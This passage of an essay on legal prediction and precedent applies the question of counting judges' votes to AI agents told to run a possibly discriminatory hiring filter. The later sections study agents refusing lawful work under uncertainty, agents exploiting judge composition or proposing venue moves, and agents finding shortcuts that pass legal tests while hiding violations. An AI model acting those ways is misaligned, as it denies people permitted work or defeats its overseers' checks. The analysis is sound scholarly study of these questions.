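Parker's method would break the rules that now govern lower federal courts. In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), an appeals court had refused to follow a 1953 precedent on investors' right to sue their brokers, because later Supreme Court decisions had undermined it. The justices agreed that the precedent was wrong and overruled it. But they told lower courts to follow any precedent that directly controls a case, even if the Court has since rejected its reasoning, and to leave overruling to the Supreme Court.

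*Agostini v. Felton* (1997) involved a count of justices even better than Parker's. In 1985 the Court had barred New York from sending public school teachers into religious schools to give remedial lessons. In a 1994 case, five sitting justices said the Court should reconsider or overrule that decision. New York's school board argued that these statements had changed the law. The Court held that the views of five justices, in a case that didn't present the question, had not changed the law. It then overruled the 1985 decision by five votes to four, with the same five justices in the majority.

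A forecaster in 1994 could have named the winning side and all five votes. The Court still held that the trial judge was right to reject the board's request, because the justices themselves had not yet acted. That holding is the clearest official indication that an accurate vote count is not law, at least where a binding precedent exists. Under the same rule, the children in *Barnette* would have stayed expelled for several more months.

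No binding precedent covers the hiring filter, so *Rodriguez de Quijas* and *Agostini* don't directly forbid a judge to forecast how a higher court would treat it. Judges sometimes have to make such forecasts. When a losing party asks a trial judge to suspend an order during an appeal, for example, the judge must consider how likely the appeal is to succeed. Avery (2022), in *Predicting, Up and Down*, calls this predicting up, as distinct from predicting what the people subject to a ruling will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime.

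#### Decisions without a majority

Counting justices' likely votes comes closest to being accepted as evidence of the law when the Supreme Court decides a case without a majority agreeing on the reason. Some lawyers then treat the holding as whichever rule best predicts the Court's future behaviour, an approach that *Plurality Decisions and the Ambiguity of Precedential Authority* calls the prediction model.

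In *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), the justices divided four to one to four over which wetlands the Clean Water Act protects. Four proposed a narrow test, Anthony Kennedy proposed a different one, and the four dissenters would have protected any wetland that passed either. In *United States v. Johnson* (2006), the First Circuit held that the government could win by meeting either test, because at least five justices would side with it whichever test it met.

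The reasoning was arithmetically sound, but it depended on who the nine justices were. By 2023 only three of them were still on the Court, all from the group that had wanted the narrow test, and a new majority adopted essentially that test in *Sackett v. EPA*. The First Circuit's rule, like Parker's count, had come from published opinions, but it lasted only until the votes changed.

#### Guessing what a state court would do

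Federal courts often decide disputes under state law, for instance when citizens of different states sue each other. Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), they have had to apply that law as the state's own courts would. If the state's highest court hasn't ruled on a question, the federal judge makes an "Erie guess" about how it would rule. Clerkin (2021) collects cases in which federal judges went further and predicted that a state's highest court would abandon its own precedent. Federal judges may therefore decline to follow a state precedent because they expect it to be overruled, although *Rodriguez de Quijas* forbids them to do this with a U.S. Supreme Court precedent.

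The difference exists because *Erie* aims to have a case come out the same way in federal and state courts within the same state. A federal judge defeats that aim by applying a state precedent that is bound to be overruled. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Huddleston v. Dwyer* (1944), a federal appeals court must reverse even a judgment that was correct when the trial judge made it, if the state's courts have since changed their rulings.

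The same aim supports considering who sits on the state court. In December 2022 the North Carolina Supreme Court, with a Democratic majority, ruled against the state's voter identification law and its electoral maps. Republicans had won control of the court in the November election. After they took their seats, the court reheard both cases and reversed itself in April 2023. A forecaster who relied only on the December opinions would have missed both reversals, which the election results could have helped predict.

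Judges usually describe the evidence for an Erie guess in more traditional terms. In *McKenna v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), the Third Circuit listed the state's precedents, similar decisions, carefully considered remarks in opinions, scholarly works, and "any other reliable data" that would convincingly show how the state court would decide. Taken literally, that last phrase covers election results. But a lawyer could cite everything else on the list as legal authority, which suggests that the judges meant other sources of that kind.

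Dorf's objection applies here too. A federal judge who counted the likely votes of a state high court's members would in effect be announcing that an election had changed the state's contract law, before the new judges had heard a case. Those judges might still follow precedent. In nearly every state, a federal court can avoid the problem by sending the question to the state's highest court.

### A judge's reasons and a judge's traits

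Parker's opinion and the Third Circuit's list both suggest a compromise in which judges' published legal arguments count as evidence of the law but their personal traits do not. Traits such as party, temperament, ambition and susceptibility to pressure help predict a vote without giving anyone a reason to vote that way.

Lawyers already observe this distinction in court. The applicant's lawyer could quote a panel member's earlier opinion that an employer must explain why a test measures something relevant to the job. The lawyer could not tell the panel to rule for the applicant because two of its members are Democratic appointees, or because a third hopes for promotion and fears bad publicity. Those things might be true and might even decide the case, but they have no bearing on what "business necessity" means.

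*Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law* describes evidence that bias, and even the time of day, can affect judicial decisions. An accurate predictive model would have to include such factors, even though they should play no part in the decisions. If judges ruled for employers more often in the afternoon because they were tired, a forecaster should consider when a case will be heard, but the time of the hearing would not affect what Title VII permits.

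A judge's traits can also mislead where the judge's reasons would not. Felix Frankfurter was a Jewish immigrant who had advised the American Civil Liberties Union, and someone who knew only that might have expected him to side with a persecuted religious minority in *Barnette*. He instead voted to uphold the compulsory flag salute, as anyone who had read his majority opinion in *Gobitis* would have expected.

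#### Why a random draw can't reveal the law

There is a probabilistic argument against using party as legal evidence. A fact is evidence for a claim only if the fact is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A court that draws panels by lot is equally likely to draw three Democratic appointees whether or not the filter violates the statute. The draw therefore isn't evidence of whether the filter violates the statute, even if it greatly changes the forecast of the ruling.

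The panel's actual ruling is different, because judges who have studied a case are presumably somewhat more likely to rule against a filter that really is unlawful. Knowing their politics then helps a reader decide how much the ruling proves. Suppose a lawyer starts with even odds that the filter is unlawful, and the two kinds of panel would rule against it at these invented rates:

| Panel | If the filter is unlawful | If the filter is lawful | Chance that it is unlawful, after a ruling against it |
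|---|---|---|---|
| Three Democratic appointees | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Three Republican appointees | 50% | 20% | 71% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. For the Democratic appointees it is

(0.80 × 0.5) / (0.80 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.5) = 0.55

A ruling against the filter is better evidence when it comes from judges who seldom rule that way. In both cases, the lawyer's estimate stays at 50 percent when the panel is announced. Ideology can therefore help someone work out what the law is, by showing which rulings to discount. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) mentions a similar proposal to use prediction to identify correct outcomes and so reduce the effects of judges' partiality.

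The calculation assumes that the filter was lawful or unlawful before anyone ruled. Dworkin would accept that assumption, but Hart would reject it for a question at the uncertain edge of a rule. Under Holmes's definition, the draw of judges changes the law. Anyone who finds that consequence unacceptable has a reason to reject the definition.

#### When party predicts the reasoning

The line between reasons and traits is harder to hold if party predicts votes because presidents choose judges for how they read statutes.

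Suppose 80 percent of Republican appointees and 30 percent of Democratic appointees read statutes literally. Suppose also that, regardless of party, literal readers rule for the company 70 percent of the time and other judges 40 percent. Republican appointees would then rule for the company 64 percent of the time and Democratic appointees 49 percent. This 15-point gap exists only because more Republican appointees read statutes literally. A forecaster who learns a judge's method from the judge's opinions can therefore ignore party.

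Even in this favourable example, party is only a clue to which argument a judge accepts and gives no reason to think the argument is right. The lawyer can look up the argument for a literal reading and assess it on its merits. The number of judges who hold it adds little evidence that it is right if presidents selected them for holding it. But a president's political motive for appointing a textualist doesn't make the textualist's reading of the statute wrong either.

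Restricting a forecaster to published opinions would not keep judges' personal traits out of its predictions. *Early Career Citations* finds that the sources judges cite early in their careers reveal their idiosyncrasies and help predict their later judgments, and Truscott and Romano estimate ideology from the wording of opinions. Stiglitz's model learns the justices' "personalities, preferences, and jurisprudential commitments" from the same records, and its forecasts don't show how much each contributed. Even a model that reads only legal reasoning could use it just to identify the judge.

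So the distinction must depend on how someone uses an opinion. Suppose one judge on the panel has written that a correlation alone never proves business necessity, and the company's lawyer gives the applicant a 55 percent chance of winning. The judge then retires before oral argument, and the lawyer sensibly lowers the chance to 45 percent because the applicant has lost a likely vote. The opinion is still in the law reports, and its reasoning is as strong as before. If the lawyer also became more confident that the filter was lawful, the lawyer had been treating the judge's vote as if it were the judge's reasoning.

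## Whether an AI that follows the law should weigh who will decide

The lawyer in that example only has to revise some advice. An AI agent told to run the hiring filter must run it, refuse or ask for help, so it needs a way to turn unsettled law into a decision. O'Keefe and colleagues also want outsiders to be able to tell whether an agent is honestly trying to interpret the law or only rationalising what its user wants.

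### Why an agent might predict a court

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own reading of the statute and the cases would sometimes reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions", and that agents ready to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. They find it more appealing for the agent to act on its prediction of how a court would rule. Courts have the authority to settle disputes about the law, so the prediction ties the agent to a human institution that American lawyers already accept.

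An agent can use predictions this way without adopting Holmes's definition of law. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that even if the prediction theory is wrong about what law is, a prediction may still be a reasonable basis for acting when the law is uncertain.

Predictions are less helpful for questions that no court is likely to hear, including questions about many of the rules that bind the US executive branch. Suppose a federal official asks an agent to spend money from one account on a programme that Congress funded from another, and nobody outside the government has lost enough to be able to sue. The agent could ask how a court would rule if it heard the question, but it couldn't base a forecast on particular judges because the court is hypothetical.

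In practice, the answer often comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch on the president's behalf. An agent that always accepted its opinions would be following the president's lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law could require government agents to refuse an interpretation the president has adopted.

Most disputes like one over the hiring filter never reach a court. If the company makes applicants agree to private arbitration, an appellate ruling becomes even less likely, but the filter's effect on women doesn't change. The agent should therefore predict how a court would rule if it heard a case, and ignore how likely a case is to get there.

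#### What the agent must leave out

A capable agent might be able to influence the ruling it is trying to predict. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let its predictions rely on bribing or intimidating judges, illegally hiding evidence, committing perjury or persuading the president to grant a pardon. Any of these could change how a case ends without making the underlying conduct legal. O'Keefe and colleagues want limits similar to those on a federal court making an Erie guess about state law, which could not properly rely on a belief that the state court's swing justice takes bribes.

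The same reasoning seems to exclude some lawful kinds of influence. The company could hire better lawyers than a rejected applicant can afford. It could also settle strong cases generously, so that only weak ones reach an appeals court. Both would improve its odds, but neither affects whether gaps in work history matter to scheduling. An agent that took these advantages into account would find more conduct lawful for rich clients than for poor ones.

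The comparison with the Erie guess doesn't settle whether an AI agent should consider judges' ideology. A judge isn't corrupt for being liberal or conservative, and the rules for Erie guesses don't clearly forbid considering who sits on the state court. An agent could obey every limit that O'Keefe and colleagues propose and still raise its estimate of the chance of a particular ruling because three Democratic appointees will hear the case.

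### Three policies for the same filter

An invented example shows how considering the judges could change the agent's decision. Suppose the agent refuses to run the filter if it thinks the chance that the filter is unlawful is above 0.55, and the company is in the invented circuit with seven Republican and five Democratic appointees. The chance of a ruling against the filter there is 0.35 before three Republican appointees, 0.45 or 0.60 before a mixed panel, and 0.75 before three Democratic appointees.

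If the agent's forecast depends on which judges are drawn, it runs the filter when at least two of the three are Republican appointees. That happens in 64 percent of draws, and the agent refuses in the rest. Before the draw, its forecast is 0.50, so it would start running the filter and might stop on the day the court posts the judges' names.

A second agent makes its forecast without considering who is on the panel, using appeals from the whole country in years when each party had appointed half the judges. With the same rates for each kind of panel, the forecast is 0.53, and the agent runs the filter for every panel.

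A third agent relies on its own legal judgement. After reading the statute and the older cases, it puts the chance that the filter is unlawful at 0.60, mainly because the company can't explain why gaps in work history matter. It refuses regardless of who is on the panel.

| Policy | Estimate the agent acts on | What the agent does | Decisions that conflict with the panel's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
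| Judge-specific forecast | 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 or 0.75 | Runs the filter for 64% of draws and refuses for 36% | 41% |
| Composition-blind forecast | 0.53 | Always runs the filter | 50% |
| Own legal judgement | 0.60 | Always refuses | 50% |

A decision conflicts with the ruling if the agent runs a filter the panel would hold unlawful or refuses to run one the panel would uphold. Decisions based on the judge-specific forecast conflict least often, but two in five still do.

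The comparison changes if the filter is already lawful or unlawful before anyone rules. If it is unlawful, the agent with the judge-specific forecast wrongly runs it in 64 percent of draws. If it is lawful, that agent wrongly refuses in 36 percent. It can't be right every time because it treats the same filter differently across draws. Each of the other agents makes the same choice in every draw, so it is either always right or always wrong.

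The composition-blind forecast understates the risk for a company about to face three Democratic appointees, giving 0.53 when the actual risk is 0.75. It also still depends on judges' politics, because the past rulings it uses reflect the politics of the judges who made them. The forecast would be 0.49 if Republican appointees had held 60 percent of the seats in the years it draws on, and 0.57 if Democratic appointees had, in which case the agent would refuse. The politics of judges who may have retired would then determine what the agent does, and the manager would have no way of seeing it.

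An agent's legal judgement can differ from the courts' even when its reasoning is good. In Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than the federal judges did, as law students also had. The judges have the authority to decide, so a company that relied on the model's view could lose before them, even if some people would consider the model the better judge.

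These results depend on the threshold for refusing. If it were 0.50 instead of 0.55, the composition-blind agent would always refuse instead of always running the filter, and the other two would behave as before. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that an agent should refuse everything it thinks may be unlawful, partly because it is often hard to predict how a law will apply, but they don't propose a threshold. A lower one seems sensible where a mistake would do serious and lasting harm.

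The agent also has better options than running the filter or refusing. It could offer the manager a version that doesn't penalise gaps in work history, or recommend the study described earlier. If the study showed why the gaps matter, every panel's rate would fall by 15 points, and the agent with the judge-specific forecast would refuse only if the panel were three Democratic appointees, which happens in one draw in 22.

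### Following the law or following the judges

Critics of judge-specific forecasts can object that an agent using them follows the expected preferences of particular judges rather than the law, and so treats the same conduct differently in different circuits. Suppose the company also hires in the second invented circuit, where nine of the twelve judges are Democratic appointees and the forecast is 0.64. The agent would run the filter for jobs in the first circuit and refuse to run it in the second, although neither circuit's appeals court has ruled on the question. Federal law does sometimes differ between circuits, but normally because a court has published a decision that people can read and challenge.

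The agent's conduct would also change with judicial appointments. If Democratic appointees replaced two of the seven Republican appointees in the first circuit, the forecast would rise from 0.50 to 0.56, and the agent would start refusing only because the Senate had confirmed two judges. Dorf's objection to judges who forecast in this way applies equally to an agent.

A company could make the filter acceptable to the agent by moving. If it transferred the scheduling jobs, the hiring office and the records from the second circuit to the first, the forecast would fall from 0.64 to 0.50. Companies often choose a location for its laws, as many do when they incorporate in Delaware, but this move would change only the judges. An agent that is good at planning might itself suggest the move, which comes close to the kind of influence that O'Keefe and colleagues want it to ignore.

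*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes two ways to make AI agents obey the law. The first follows Holmes's "bad man" and relies on penalties, such as disabling an agent that breaks the law. Kolt doubts that penalties would reliably deter AI agents, since their motives may differ from those of people and companies. The second follows Hart and aims for agents that accept the law as a standard for their own conduct. Kolt finds this more attractive in theory but isn't sure developers can achieve it, because agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a test without meeting its purpose. An agent that runs the filter only when the panel looks friendly behaves more like Holmes's bad man than like an agent that accepts the law as its own standard.

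#### The case for considering the judges

Defenders of judge-specific forecasts can reply that every precedent the agent reads came from a particular panel, and that a different panel might have decided the case differently. On this view, an agent that relies on past rulings and ignores the current judges is still following the particular judges who decided the earlier cases.

This is a fair point about where doctrine comes from, but a past ruling differs from an expected one. The court heard both sides and usually gave reasons, and a higher court could reverse the ruling. A law-following agent has to obey an order from a judge with authority over the company, even if that judge has eccentric views, but it has no duty to obey an order the judge hasn't given and may never give.

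Defenders also argue that ignoring known facts produces bad estimates of risk. Once the court has announced a panel of three Democratic appointees, a company told that its risk of losing is 53 percent instead of 75 percent may turn down a settlement it should have accepted. Zambrano makes a related criticism of research that treats a judge's identity as noise to remove.

Advisers also owe their clients candid advice. American lawyers' professional rules require it and let lawyers discuss political considerations as well as the law. According to Lawfare, participants at the workshop on law-following AI overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties, or legal duties of loyalty and care. An adviser with such duties could hardly keep quiet about a panel that made defeat likely. Large companies would get the information from their law firms anyway, so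 an AI agent that withheld it would mainly disadvantage small employers and rejected applicants.

Both arguments are convincing reasons to tell the company about the judges, but they don't show that the agent should run the filter because the judges are conservative or refuse because they are liberal. An accurate warning about a lawsuit helps the company decide whether to settle, but the women the filter rejects have the same rights whichever panel hears the case.

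### Possible remedies

An agent might be able to use information about judges without letting it determine what the agent considers lawful. Three of the remedies below are original suggestions and have no experimental support: giving two separate answers, using panel composition only to widen the agent's uncertainty, and swapping the judges' names. Another remedy, measuring disagreement among interpreters, comes from published research, but applying it to the hiring filter is also an original suggestion.

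#### Give two answers

The agent could write a legal judgement and a litigation forecast as separate documents. The legal judgement would give a 0.60 chance that the filter is unlawful and explain why, without mentioning who will hear the case. The forecast would give a 0.50 chance of losing before an unknown panel, along with the chance of losing before each kind of panel. The agent would use only the legal judgement to decide whether to run the filter, but the company's lawyers would get both documents.

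The workshop proceedings support part of this idea. Lawfare calls predicting court rulings a crucial task for law-following AI but adds that prediction isn't enough, because the legal system also depends on explanations. Some researchers represent a legal argument as a graph that connects each conclusion to the reasons for it, so that a reader can check every step. The fact that an applicant's panel has two Democratic appointees could not serve as a reason in such a graph.

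US tax rules make a similar distinction. An adviser who gives written advice on whether a tax position is correct may not consider the chance that nobody will audit the return.

The drawback is that the agent must rely on its own reading of the law, which is what worried O'Keefe and colleagues. It could check with a human lawyer, but Lawfare notes that doing so for every legal question would make agents much less efficient. The agent therefore needs a way to identify questions that are too uncertain for it to decide alone.

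#### Widen the range without moving the centre

Differences between panels can help identify those questions. The agent would start from the composition-blind forecast of 0.53 and keep it after the court names the panel. It would then estimate how much the answer depends on which judges a court draws. If each party had appointed half the judges in the country, the standard deviation of the panels' rates (their typical distance from the average) would be about 12 points, so the agent would work with a range from 0.41 to 0.65.

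Because that range includes the threshold of 0.55, the agent would ask a lawyer. If a company instead wanted to exclude nearly all women for no reason, the chance of an adverse ruling might run from 0.95 before the friendliest panel to 0.99 before the least friendly. The whole range would be far above the threshold, so the agent could refuse without asking anyone. Knowing who the judges are would not change what the agent does in either case.

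This method isn't neutral if the agent treats a wide range as a reason to refuse, because refusing helps whichever side benefits when nothing happens. With the hiring filter, refusing mostly helps the women it would reject. If the question were whether the company owed someone a disputed payment, refusing would help the company. When the range is wide, the agent should therefore consult a person, and refuse only if nobody suitable is available and the possible harm is serious.

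#### Swap the judges

A developer could test whether an agent keeps its legal judgement separate from its litigation forecast by asking the same question many times and changing only the judges' names. The forecast may change, but the legal judgement should stay the same. If the legal judgement averages 0.60 with three conservative judges and 0.66 with three liberal ones, the judges' politics have influenced it.

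The developer has to repeat the test because agents built on language models can respond differently each time, as Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. The developer also has to hold the precedents constant, because a different legal judgement may be correct in a circuit with different precedents.

An agent that passes this test by ignoring a list of names could still fail in use when it recognises a judge from a quoted opinion. Kolt and colleagues also warn that developers who try to improve scores on legal benchmarks may inadvertently produce systems whose violations of the law are harder to detect. Developers should therefore vary the test, for example by revealing the judges through their past opinions or the name of a courthouse.

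#### Measure disagreement among interpreters

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, estimate how ambiguous a rule is without referring to any judge. They start with a set of "reasonable interpreters". To count as reasonable, an interpreter must rely on the text of the rule, have legal or practical support for its method, and reason consistently. Each one decides whether some conduct complies with the rule, and the amount of disagreement is the entropy of their answers:

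H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of interpreters who give answer y. With twelve interpreters, H is 0 if they all agree, 0.81 if they split nine to three, and 1 if they split six to six, which is the highest possible value for a yes-or-no question.

He and colleagues had five open-weight language models judge whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. The rate was more than 85 percent for a rule about equality and protection against discrimination, among the highest of any rule.

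They then took the five rules with the most disagreement and told the models how to interpret them, using twelve methods based on legal ones. These included reading a rule narrowly, by keeping close to its text, and reading it broadly, in light of its purpose. The models usually disagreed less when they all had the same instruction, though some methods reduced disagreement only for some rules. Without instructions, the models tended towards broad readings, some more strongly than others.

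An agent could apply the twelve methods to the hiring filter. If the methods split six to six, the agent would treat the question as unsettled and consult a lawyer. Entropy gives a nine-to-three split for the company the same score as a nine-to-three split against it, so it suits the method of widening the range without moving the centre.

The rules in the experiment were guidelines for chatbots, so the results don't show that the measure works for statutes. Interpreters can also agree on a wrong reading. Choosing the interpreters is a little like appointing judges. Ten of the twelve methods come from a collection by Bryan Garner and Antonin Scalia, the Supreme Court's best-known textualist, and interpreters whose methods put more emphasis on purpose might divide differently over "business necessity". But critics can read the list of methods and argue for changes, which they can't do with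 a random draw of judges.

He et al. also propose rewriting ambiguous rules until the interpreters agree. A developer can rewrite its own instructions to an agent this way, but only Congress can rewrite Title VII.

An agent that finds a question unsettled should be able to say so. Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, object that language models always answer legal questions, even where overlapping biodiversity treaties leave the obligations contested. They want models to be able to leave such questions formally unresolved. With the filter, the agent could explain the arguments on both sides, offer the version without the penalty for gaps, and leave the choice to the company's lawyers. The lawyers might still choose the original filter, but a person would then have made the decision and could answer for it.

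### When many agents give the same answer

A lawyer who wrongly predicts how judges will rule misleads one client, but a widely used AI model could give the same wrong advice to thousands of employers. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a system in which one district judge could change how every law-following agent interprets the law. If a developer updated its agents after each ruling, one judge's mistake or unusual philosophy could affect the whole country. Judges would also face more pressure because more would depend on each decision.

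Judge-specific forecasts could let a judge's views affect behavior elsewhere before the judge rules. Suppose agents everywhere revised their estimates when a court assigned a closely watched case to a judge. A plaintiff could then immediately change how agents in other states behaved just by filing in a division with only one judge.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that three district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should be the first to hear disputes about the law governing such agents. They base the proposal on a procedure that Congress created for certain election cases, in which public acceptance of the result is especially important.

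The proposal would prevent anyone from choosing the judge, and it would protect well against rare views. If one district judge in ten holds such a view and the judges vote independently, the chance that it prevails falls from 10 percent with a single judge to about 3 percent with three. The proposal would protect much less against common views. If three judges in ten hold the view, the chance falls only from 30 to 22 percent, and if half do, it doesn't fall at all. The answer to a question that divides judges by party would still depend heavily on which judges were drawn, and it would apply to every agent at once.

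Agents that rely on their own legal judgement have a similar problem, because their answers come from a small number of companies. Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture", in which many agents share the values and errors of a few underlying models. Lawfare asks whether a law-following agent should be a textualist or look to a law's purpose, and points out that agents would automatically apply the developers' choice on a large scale. A developer making this choice could influence employers as much as a court does, without having to hear from the applicants or face an appeal.

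Suppose 1,000 employers ask their own lawyers about the filter. If 600 lawyers advise against it and 400 approve it, some employers will run the filter, some applicants will sue, and courts will eventually rule. If all 1,000 employers instead use the agent that puts the chance of illegality at 0.60, nobody will run the filter, and if the agent is wrong, no court will get the chance to correct it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and Kolt and colleagues think that AI systems that never contested an established interpretation could create serious problems.

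#### Fewer cases and thinner precedent

Stiglitz expects accurate forecasts to reduce the number of test cases, and that loss would extend well beyond landmarks such as *Brown*. Most legal change probably comes from minor cases, in which a court explains why an old ruling doesn't apply to new facts. When parties settle such a case because a model has predicted who will win, the court never writes that explanation. An agent that refuses to run the filter prevents even the dispute from arising.

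The evidence for thinner precedent involves causes other than forecasting. Stiglitz cites research by Samuel Issacharoff and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, who found that state courts were deciding fewer cases about electronic consumer contracts and so had fewer chances to develop the law on them. Forecasting could have a similar effect, but that is still a prediction. The effect may also partly correct itself, because models with fewer new opinions to train on would become less accurate, parties would misjudge their chances more often, and more disputes would return to court. Stiglitz doubts that this correction would necessarily leave the legal system healthy.

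Judges might also start to defer to the forecasts. In March 2026, Chief Justice John Roberts worried that ruling against a confident prediction of who will win might take "a great deal of courage", as Stiglitz reports. A judge-specific forecast could create more pressure than a general one, because three named judges would see how others expect them to vote. If they followed it, the forecast would seem accurate, and their ruling would become training data for the next model. The models could then keep repeating a pattern that the judges would otherwise have abandoned.

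Courts could make judge-specific forecasts less accurate by publishing unsigned opinions or, like several European courts, by not publishing dissents. Stiglitz cautions that such changes could also affect how judges decide cases. An unsigned opinion can still give full reasons, so agents would have what they need to form a legal judgement even after losing much of what they use to profile individual judges.
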